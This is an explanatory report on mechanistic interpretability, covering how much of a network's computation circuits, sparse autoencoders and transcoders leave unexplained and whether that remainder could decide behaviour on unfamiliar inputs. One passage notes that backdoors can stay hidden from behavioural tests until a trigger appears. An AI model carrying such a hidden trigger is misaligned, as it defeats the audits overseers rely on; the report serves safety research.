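# The unexplained part of a neural network's computation, and whether it could dominate behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

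## What is the unexplained part of a neural network's computation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps (the weights), so nobody knows beforehand which part of the network does what. Researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. For some behaviours they have found a small set of parts that reproduces most of what the network does on ordinary text, but some of the computation always remains unexplained.

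*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. The unexplained remainder would be a minor problem if explanations only had to describe familiar cases. Under this definition, though, an explanation that covers nearly everything on ordinary text can still fall short if the part it omits matters more on other text.

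### Layers and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel and carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

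The sublayers do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. If s is the residual stream at one position as it enters a layer, the layer performs two updates:

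s′ = s + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

s″ = s′ + MLP(s′)

At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. The network's activations are the numbers it computes in the stream and inside the sublayers for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

The additive structure lets researchers isolate a single component's contribution and subtract it. It also means that what one layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A contribution that nobody has explained at layer 3 is therefore still part of the input at layer 30.

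### Features, circuits and ablation

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time fails for many neurons because they respond to unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They proposed features as the basic unit instead. A feature is a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer) that researchers take to stand for a single concept. One possible reason that features and neurons do not match one to one is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once.

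The same essay defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, a set of features with the weighted connections between them. Researchers now use the word for any subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, including name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong one. Their three quantitative tests supported the explanation but also pointed to "remaining gaps in our understanding".

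Researchers decide what belongs to a circuit mainly by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's contribution, running the network again and comparing the outputs. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset, which keeps what the component contributes on every input and removes only what varies between inputs. A related technique, patching, inserts the value that the component takes on a different input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) illustrates patching with the phrases "The teacher" and "The teachers". The researcher runs the model on the singular phrase, replaces one activation with its value from the plural run, and measures how far the model's output shifts from "is" towards "are". A large shift means that the activation strongly influences the choice of verb. Marks and colleagues average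 such effects over many examples and keep the components whose effect exceeds a threshold, so the circuit's boundary depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions and there are more of them than dimensions, someone has to find the directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common method. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. For an activation a, with rebuilt version â, the result is

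a = â + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. Even so, the errors held between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the next step transforms it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input might show that this feature causes a later feature to activate, but not whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some inputs where the Polish surname feature is active.

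Their remedy is the transcoder. It has the same architecture as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that it imitates the computation as well as the representation. Its training loss is

‖MLP(a) − TC(a)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(a) is the transcoder's output, z is the list of its feature activations and λ sets the price of using more of them. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another in a later layer is then a product of two numbers: the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, and the match between the two features' directions, which depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues can therefore read the second number as a fact about the transcoders on all inputs. It is a fact about the original MLPs only so far as the transcoders imitate them well.

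A transcoder can take the place of an MLP inside a network. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces a network's MLPs with a more elaborate "cross-layer" transcoder, then traces the steps of individual computations through the resulting "replacement model". These steps are the replacement model's, and the original network's may differ.

### The output as a sum

All of these explanations fit one piece of notation. Let x now be a whole input, and let f(x) be some number taken from the model's output, for example the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Let g(x) be the value that the explanation predicts, which researchers usually get by running only the explained parts. Then

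f(x) = g(x) + r(x)

and r(x) is the remainder. The equation holds for any explanation, good or bad, because it defines r as the difference between the other two terms. It does not mean that the network computes g and r separately and adds them at the end. Note also that f is what the model does, right or wrong. GPT-2 small picked the correct name on 79.7% of the prompts in the run that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports, and a full explanation has to reproduce the other fifth as well.

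The remainder, r, commonly takes one of two forms. With a circuit, it comes from the components left out. If a researcher mean-ablates those components, replacing their outputs with averages, then g already includes their average contribution, and r contains only their departures from that average and the effects of those departures on later computation. A component that barely varies on the researcher's prompts adds almost nothing to r on those prompts. It may be idle in general, or it may respond strongly to something the prompts never contain, and the researcher cannot tell which from the ablation.

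With an SAE or a transcoder, the remainder comes from the reconstruction error. Write h for the rest of the network, from the point of replacement onwards. If the original activation is â + ε and the explanation supplies only â, then

r(x) = h(â + ε) − h(â)

So the reconstruction error and the remainder in the output are different quantities. The effect of ε on the output depends on how strongly the later layers respond to its direction as well as on its size, so a small error can matter more than a large one. Both forms can occur in one explanation. Marks and colleagues build circuits out of SAE features and give the reconstruction errors their own nodes. Sharkey and colleagues remark that such error nodes contain "everything else".

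### Two distributions

The question of whether r stays small off-distribution is ambiguous, because an input can be off-distribution for the model or for the explanation. It is off-distribution for the model if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, which for a language model is usually an enormous quantity of text. It is off-distribution for the explanation if it comes from a different distribution than the data researchers used to fit or test the explanation. This data can include the text on which they fitted an SAE, the prompts on which they found a circuit, the dataset that supplied the averages for mean ablation, and the examples on which they tested the result. It is generally smaller than the training data and often much narrower.

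A circuit found on one set of sentences may not fully carry over to others, even when they have the same grammatical form. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement and tested them on held-out sentences of the same form. The model's early layers mostly handle specific tokens, and the held-out sentences did not necessarily contain the tokens in the discovery set. They therefore measured their circuits from layer 2 onwards, since they had no reason to expect the earlier part to carry over. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests for the same kind of gap by finding circuits on one wording of a task and scoring them on another.

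Chat models provide a clearer example of inputs that are familiar to the model but not to the SAE used to explain it. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs of the same size trained on the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small conversational model, one using web text and the other using chat logs. The researchers used both to approximate the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Such instructions are familiar to a chat model but were mostly new to the web-text SAE, which needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The gap looked modest on chat data in general, where the web-text SAE captured 75.42% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE captured 81.16%. The researchers suspect that harmful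 instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE of limited size to devote a feature to them. They tested only one small model with one SAE per dataset, so the figures may not carry over to larger models.

### Why extrapolation matters

People can already test a model on familiar inputs by running it, so they want explanations that also hold on unfamiliar ones. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, notes that machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution, while a safety claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case and inputs outside the distribution. He hopes that a complete set of features could be enumerated, giving researchers a way to reason about all of the model's behaviour, though he calls this hope vague and highly speculative. Sharkey and colleagues argue similarly that no finite set of behavioural tests can capture behaviour that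 appears only in unforeseen circumstances, such as a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Someone who knew all the mechanisms could say that none of them would make the model deliberately misbehave, or, more modestly, that none of them has to do with bioweapons. Such claims are only as reliable as the list of known mechanisms, which does not yet include those in the unexplained part of the computation.

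In an early study, Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. They also acknowledged that some rare second kind of stimulus might make the same neurons fire.

If the average size of r(x) is small over the inputs on which researchers have checked an explanation, can r(x) still be large enough on other inputs to decide what the model does? When f is the difference between the scores of two candidate answers, r decides the answer if it has the opposite sign to g and is larger in size. The explanation then predicts the wrong answer. Suppose g is 3 on every prompt about John and Mary, and r stays between −0.3 and 0.3 on the familiar ones. The explanation predicts the model's answer correctly on all the familiar prompts. But if r is −5 on an unfamiliar prompt, f is −2, so the model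 outputs "John" while the explanation predicts "Mary".

How hard this is to rule out depends on which data the strange prompt differs from. If the prompt is ordinary text that the researchers didn't use, they can collect more text like it and refit the explanation, as the chat SAE shows. If the prompt is unlike anything in the model's training data, nobody has a representative sample over which to average r.

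## How much do current explanations leave out?

Researchers usually report the share of a model that an explanation covers and leave the reader to work out the remainder. These percentages are hard to compare because some describe the model's internal activations, others describe its output, and nearly all depend on the baseline the researcher chooses as zero. The same explanation can score 98% on one scale and 27% on another.

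### Variance, loss and faithfulness

The simplest measure looks only at activations. For an SAE that turns each activation a into a rebuilt version â, the fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

where ā is the mean activation over the dataset. The numerator is the average squared size of the reconstruction error. The denominator is what that average would be if the SAE ignored its input and always returned ā. The Qwen SAE trained on chat logs, for example, had an FVU of 18.84% on chat data. FVU is cheap to compute because it ignores the rest of the network, but for the same reason it cannot show how much the error matters to the output.

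Loss recovered measures the output. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 if the model was certain and right, and 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half. Then

loss recovered = (L_base − L_expl) / (L_base − L_model)

where L_model is the full model's loss, L_expl is the loss when only the explained computation runs, and L_base is the loss of a damaged baseline. If these are 3, 3.5 and 5, the explanation recovers 1.5 of the 2 points, or 75%.

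A circuit usually concerns one behaviour, so researchers replace the loss with a task score m, such as the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and m(∅) is the score with the circuit mean-ablated too. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the empty circuit 1, then F = 3/4. The remainder on a prompt is r = m(M) − m(C), so 1 − F is the remainder divided by the difference between the full model's score and the empty circuit's. F exceeds 1 when the omitted components make the right answer less likely and the circuit scores higher without them.

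### Causal scrubbing

A high faithfulness score suggests that a researcher has found the right components, but it does not show that the researcher is right about what those components do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test both claims together.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of simple computations and matches each one to a part of the network. In Redwood's toy example, the input contains three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either test succeeded. The third number and part C are supposed to be irrelevant. If the explanation is correct, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is greater than 3 in both.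 C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every kind of swap allowed by the explanation, drawing the replacement inputs at random from the dataset. If the explanation is accurate, the network should perform as well with these swaps as without them.

Redwood tests the claim that a component carries no relevant information about a particular input by replacing the component's activation with one from another real input, chosen at random. This removes only the information about the original input and keeps the activation within its usual range. Replacing the activation with zero or an average can put the network into states it never normally enters, with unpredictable effects on its performance.

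Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers identified the three attention heads that pass the important information to the output and described what each one checks. This explanation recovered 93% of the performance. When they added claims about how the heads obtain their information, the figure fell to 88% or 84%, depending on the claim, and to 72% with all the claims together. A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. An explanation that said only that the whole network computes whether the string is balanced would score 100% but explain nothing. A percentage therefore means little unless we also know how detailed the explanation is.

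In the second test, Redwood studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head uses the earlier pair to raise the score for B. The test used a two-layer model and text where induction was likely to help. The textbook account of these heads recovered 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the account so that the heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more information about the current position, and they treated three earlier heads as special cases. The revised account recovered 86%, but the longer write-up, *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads*, describes the resulting hypotheses as not fully specific or fully understandable to humans.

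Causal scrubbing can miss errors that matter on unfamiliar inputs because, as Redwood acknowledges, it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and it barely penalises confusing two that usually do. For example, in the parentheses model, the researchers first supposed that two of the heads checked only whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and this version recovered 88%. The heads also respond to whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, and adding that raised the figure to 93%. The researchers could not have known from the 88% alone that they had missed something. Yet the two versions disagree about every string like ")(", which has equal numbers but begins with a closing parenthesis, so the five-point difference would be large on a dataset made up of such strings.

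### What counts as explaining nothing

The parentheses result also shows how much a percentage depends on its baseline. Redwood set 0% at the model's loss when the correct labels are shuffled at random, which was 4.30. The full model's loss was 0.0003, and the most detailed explanation left a loss of 1.22, so it recovered (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 72%. The baseline loss is very high because the model is extremely confident and, with shuffled labels, often wrong.

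About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a classifier could ignore the string and always give a 26% probability of balance. Its loss would be 0.573, or 87% recovered on Redwood's scale, which is better than the explanation's score. The comparison is a little unfair to the explanation, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's confidence and so incurs a large loss on each mistake. It still classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. A reader could not learn any of this from the loss figure alone. One of the method's developers later admitted they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret such numbers.

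Mean ablation causes the same problem in language models. A fully mean-ablated language model can no longer use grammar, common phrases or anything else that makes text predictable, so an explanation can get most of the available credit by restoring these basics. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), one participant observed that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4 if mean ablation is the starting point.

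For example, suppose a large model has a loss of 2, a small model 3, and the mean-ablated large model 10. The small model then recovers 87.5% of the large model's performance, although it has none of the abilities unique to the large model. If the baseline is instead a table of which word tends to follow which, with a loss of 5, the small model recovers only 67%. Faithfulness also depends on the baseline. The circuit that scored 0.75 above, with m(∅) = 1, would score 0.5 if simple cues already raised m(∅) to 3.

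Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation accounts for. Another participant answered that this only rescales the number and leaves open how high it must be. They also discussed a more direct test, which is to look for a circuit that keeps 80% of the large model's advantage on a task that small models cannot do, such as hard multiple-choice questions. An explanation would then get no credit for covering only the basics. Two participants expected an attempt to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic.

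### The dispute over 98%

In the December 2023 dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris discussed replacing an induction head in a language model with code that performs strict induction. Greenblatt had worked on causal scrubbing, and Nanda was supervising several interpretability projects. One participant guessed that the replacement would recover 10–20% of the loss, compared with mean-ablating the head. Another thought that range was about right, given the causal scrubbing results. Nanda replied that he had never thought induction heads did only induction. Models also contain many variants, such as heads that match longer stretches of text.

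Nanda's best example of an explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression: when earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing tested this account on general text instead of a set of chosen prompts. Restricting the head to behaviour resembling copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on the loss. The figure fell to 30–40% when they also restricted what the head could use to decide where to look. Nanda recalled that when they examined cases where the head helped most but their filter found no copy suppression, nearly all turned out to be variants of it, such as a word that the tokenizer had split differently. He was not confident of the details, but if his recollection is right, some of the missing 23% comes from the same mechanism,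 which is less worrying than a second mechanism would be.

The other participants were less reassured, and one gave the example of a neuron that fires on French text. A model has several such neurons, and they are unlikely to all do the same job, so "detects French" is probably a rough description of something more specific. If a researcher predicted the neuron's activation from that description and subtracted the prediction from the real value, the difference might contain much of what makes the neuron useful. Nanda agreed that the neuron probably had a subtler role.

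Greenblatt argued that an explanation needs to account for around 98 or 99% of a large model's performance. He considered how much training compute a model would need to reach the loss that remains when only the explained computation runs. Large increases in compute reduce loss only slightly, so a small shortfall in the explanation corresponds to a much weaker model. He estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that covers less than 98% of its performance on web text, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, performs only as well as GPT-3.5. He added that he "should double check" the numbers, and elsewhere called the 99% threshold napkin maths, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The argument does not depend on it, because whatever makes GPT-4 more worrying than GPT-3.5 could lie entirely in the missing 2%. Greenblatt allowed that an explanation with a lower score might happen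 to include the abilities specific to GPT-4, but argued that one could not tell this from the score.

Nanda found this compelling but had two replies. The first was that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. He cited research in which larger models differed from smaller ones mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, though he noted that those models were far smaller than GPT-3.5. If he is right, an explanation could cover the crucial places with only a modest overall score, but one that scored 98% could still miss them.

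Nanda's second reply was that ablations are a clumsy test. Mean ablation changes the overall size of the vectors in the residual stream, which later layers use to rescale their inputs. Resampling can introduce information that doesn't belong. One head may partly cancel another, so removing either one alone causes damage unrelated to the task. Some of the lost performance could therefore come from the test and not from a gap in the explanation. The objection to this reply was that Nanda had given no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong in an important way. He agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained 50% contained a different algorithm. He was also open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might separate the two causes.

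The participants did not settle the matter, and discussion continued in the comments. John Wentworth thought researchers should keep working on the remainder until they can explain 99%, as other sciences do. Rohin Shah replied that, with existing methods, this would mean including so much of the model that the explanation would no longer be sparse. He guessed that the obstacle was the messiness of the models themselves and doubted that better methods would remove it, while Wentworth expected that they would. Shah was also not convinced that useful applications require 99%.

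### Loss measured in training compute

Greenblatt's comparison has since become a measurement. The pretraining compute recovered by an explanation is the share of a model's training compute at which the model, while still in training, had the same loss as the explained version has now:

compute recovered = (compute at which the training curve reached L_expl) / (total training compute)

This removes the need for a damaged model as a baseline, because the scale comes from the model's own training history. The best-known figure comes from Gao and colleagues' 2024 work on GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that replacing only one layer's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features left GPT-4 performing as well as a model trained with 10% of the original compute.

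Bushnaq and colleagues give newer figures for a much smaller model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits the model's weights into simple parts, about 10,000 of which have any effect. A second network predicts which of these matter at each token, and on average about 205 do. The researchers then measured the model's loss with different selections of parts switched on. The loss-recovered figures in the table are this report's calculations from those losses. The baseline is a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.83.

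| What runs | Loss | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Important parts, plus the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The highest figure, 82.4%, shows only that the parts nearly add up to the original weights. An explanation usually means a short list of what the model uses on a given input, and the figures for such lists are the 11.8% and 8.0% at the bottom. The same lists recover over 96% of the loss when the baseline is a uniform guess.

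The compute scale turns small differences in loss into large differences in compute, because loss falls very slowly late in training. The difference of 0.01 between the first two rows corresponds to almost 18% of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that comparisons between models assume both were trained about equally efficiently, so their 8–27% and the 10% for GPT-4 cannot be used to rank the two methods. Models with equal loss can also behave differently. A model that stopped training early may fail on quite different tokens from a full model with pieces missing, and Nanda's point about a few crucial places applies here too.

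There is less evidence for transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with the parts found by their own method, and compared the increase in loss. For a given number of active units, their method increased the loss less than both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, under each of three ways of counting the units. The comparison favoured their method because they had trained it to reproduce the model's output, but had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they matched the training objectives, their method no longer had a clear advantage, although it performed better when the test differed from the training objective. They did not convert the transcoder losses into compute. They knew of only one other method with a published figure for compute recovered, the SAEs on GPT-4, so as of May 2026 hardly anyone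 was reporting the unexplained remainder in terms of compute.

All the losses in the table are averages over text, with parts chosen by a rule or at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to remove the parts their method had marked as unimportant. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the altered model predicts the same probabilities as the original and rises as the predictions move apart. After 20 search steps the divergence was 0.83, and the model's text was still not entirely nonsensical. After 160 steps it was 25.3. Setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search is not necessarily desirable, so the larger divergences do not by themselves refute the explanation. But some ways of removing the parts marked as unimportant clearly change the model's predictions a great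 deal, and the average losses do not show this.

### When the mean hides the failures

An average over prompts can hide the fact that a circuit works on some prompts and not on others. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research projects, found a case of this while repeating one of Marks and colleagues' experiments. The team built a circuit of about 1,000 SAE features and error nodes for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompts were phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls" and not with the nearer "assistants". The circuit's mean faithfulness was 0.833, so it looks like a good explanation that leaves out only a modest amount.

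The team then plotted the faithfulness of each prompt separately. Many of the values were far outside the range from 0 to 1, mostly on prompts where the model scored the two verb forms almost equally. When m(M) is close to m(∅), the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be very large. Suppose the full model scores 0.25, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 1.7. Then F = 1.5/0.05 = 30, which is large only because the denominator is so small. One such prompt among 99 with a faithfulness of 0.5 raises the mean to about 0.8.

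To remove these cases, the team kept only the prompts on which the model favoured the right verb by more than 4 points. That left 16,433 of the original 50,538, and on these the same circuit's mean faithfulness was 0.526. Removing the outliers may not be the only reason the mean fell. Most of them had a model score between −1 and 1, but a cut-off of 4 also discards many prompts on which the model had a moderate preference, and the circuit may have done better on those. A lower cut-off would help separate the two effects.

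The team describes its results as preliminary and partial. It selected the circuit's nodes with a faster approximation than the one Marks and colleagues had used, and makes no claim about the original experiment. The filtered faithfulness values nevertheless fall clearly into two groups. The circuit works well on about half of the prompts and fails almost completely on the other half, even though all of them have the same grammatical form and the model is confident of the right answer on every one. Few prompts have a faithfulness close to the mean of 0.526.

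## What does the leftover consist of?

The agreement circuit's faithfulness score doesn't show what the circuit lacked on the prompts where it failed. The kind of error matters because, on unfamiliar inputs, some kinds would probably stay small and others could become much larger. Most of the evidence about what the leftover contains comes from SAEs, since researchers can compute an SAE's reconstruction error for any activation and study it as a vector. They often call this error "dark matter", although the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers use the name for several quantities whose values are not interchangeable.

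### Four candidates

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) gave an early list of possible causes: researchers might be training SAEs badly, SAEs might need more active features per token, part of the signal might be too dense for them, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. Since then, researchers have mostly discussed four candidates: features missing from the dictionary, structure that is not a sparse sum of directions, mistakes made by the SAE, and interference noise.

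An SAE can miss a feature because it is rare. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training favours those that most reduce the average squared error. Suppose a feature has strength 10 but is active on only one token in a million. Leaving it out adds 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, to the average. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in a hundred adds 0.01, so training favours the weaker, more common feature. But in a text about the rare feature's subject, the omission adds 100 to the squared error at every token where the feature is active. Of the candidates for the leftover, missing rare features are the most worrying on unfamiliar inputs, because they could belong to mechanisms that ordinary text hardly ever triggers.

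Some structure may not break down into a few directions. Researchers have found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, for example, where a concept's position on the circle encodes its meaning. An SAE can approximate a circle with many separate directions, each covering a short arc. Its coverage would presumably be worst on arcs that are rare in its training text, so an unfamiliar input could fall on a part of the circle that no direction covers well.

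The SAE may also activate the wrong feature, or the right feature at the wrong strength. This error involves no unknown mechanism, and a better SAE would remove it. The explanation could still give wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, where nobody has fitted the SAE to choose the right features.

Superposition causes interference noise. If a layer has more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature registers faintly on many others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) argue in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* that a network that computes in superposition should have some way to suppress this noise. If so, small random changes to an activation should barely affect the output. In GPT-2 small, the output hardly changed until they had rotated a real activation by about 40 degrees. But when they started from an artificial activation,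 drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the same perturbations changed the output immediately.

A remainder made of such noise would be harmless on ordinary text, but it might do more harm when the model's activations are unusual. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because its activations were artificial and an unusual prompt may produce quite different ones. Heimersheim acknowledges that the result may only show that GPT-2 is "weird if you go off distribution".

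### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error a linear formula could predict, as a clue to what the error consists of. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted the formulas on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested them on the rest.

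They first predicted the size of the error. For each SAE, they looked for a single vector p such that

p · a ≈ ‖ε‖²

where a is the original activation and ε the reconstruction error. The best such vector explained between 70 and 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error, although the fit was worse in the first and last few layers. Beyond the first few layers, simpler predictors such as the identity of the token, the size of the activation or the model's loss did much worse.

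Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose the error consists of missing features whose directions are perpendicular to each other and to everything else in the activation, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength. If two of them are on, with strengths 2 and 3, then ‖ε‖² = 4 + 9 = 13. Let p be the sum of all the missing directions, each multiplied by its strength. Then p · a = 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 as well. Real features vary in strength and are only roughly perpendicular, so the match is approximate.

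Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the whole error vector. They looked for a matrix B such that

B a ≈ ε

and found that the best one explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share fell as dictionaries grew wider and as more features were active per token. One dull explanation would be that SAE reconstructions are slightly too short (by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs) and that B merely corrects the length. In that case the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual value was about 0.5.

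The matrix divides the error into a linear part, B a, and a nonlinear part, ε − B a. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries widened more than tenfold with the number of active features per token held fixed. Nearly all the improvement in those layers therefore came from a smaller linear part. In other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat with width. Larger SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

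Both parts affect the model's output. Engels and colleagues replaced the original activation in Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than expected. If the nonlinear part were only noise that the later layers suppress, adding it back should have made little difference.

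### From predictable error to missing features

To interpret these results, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sum of n sparse features plus a dense part:

a = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(a)

Here yᵢ is a feature's direction and wᵢ its strength on this input. They assume that the SAE learns the m most common features, but imperfectly, with estimated strengths ŵᵢ and directions ŷᵢ. The error is then

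ε = Σ(i > m) wᵢyᵢ + Σ(i ≤ m) (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) + Dense(a)

The first sum contains the missing features. The second, called introduced error, contains the SAE's mistakes about features it has learned. Interference noise has no term of its own. It could count as part of the dense component, or as introduced error if it causes the SAE to misestimate a feature's strength.

If the missing features occupy directions largely separate from the learned ones, a matrix can extract them from the activation. Introduced error should be harder to predict this way because the SAE is a nonlinear function of its input. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear part consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced error. As an SAE gets wider, it learns more features and only the linear part shrinks. This supports their suggestion because the newly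 learned features seem to have come from the linear part.

However, the linear part cannot consist entirely of missing features. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated their trends to much wider SAEs, some linear error remained. They attribute this remaining error to dense structure, which a wider SAE of the same kind would not capture.

They also tested the method on artificial data where they knew the answer. They passed an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known features, through the same SAE again with some of its features switched off. They simulated dense structure by adding noise to the input and error by adding noise to the output. Their estimates of the two quantities correlated with the true amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the data from random directions instead of SAE features, the method failed even without any noise. So the method works on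 data that resembles the features SAEs find, which is some reason for caution about using it to identify features that SAEs miss.

The two parts also differ fairly little. Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose error split into linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. A language model then described each new feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. These predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear part. This fits the suggestion that the linear part contains more missing features, but the nonlinear part presumably has some regular structure too, since an SAE could explain 41% of its variance.

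Engels and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features on each input. This reduced total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. If the SAE introduces the nonlinear part, most of it must come from the dictionary's directions or from the limit on active features, rather than from the encoder's choice of features.

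It is still unclear why enlarging an SAE's dictionary does not remove all of its error. In their work on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the error falls towards a constant above zero as the dictionary grows, and suggested that dense structure, such as random noise, might be the reason. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that closely approximating curved structure may take more and more directions, but that curvature alone does not prove the error has a floor above zero. It adds that attributing the floor to superposition would require further assumptions and a separate argument.

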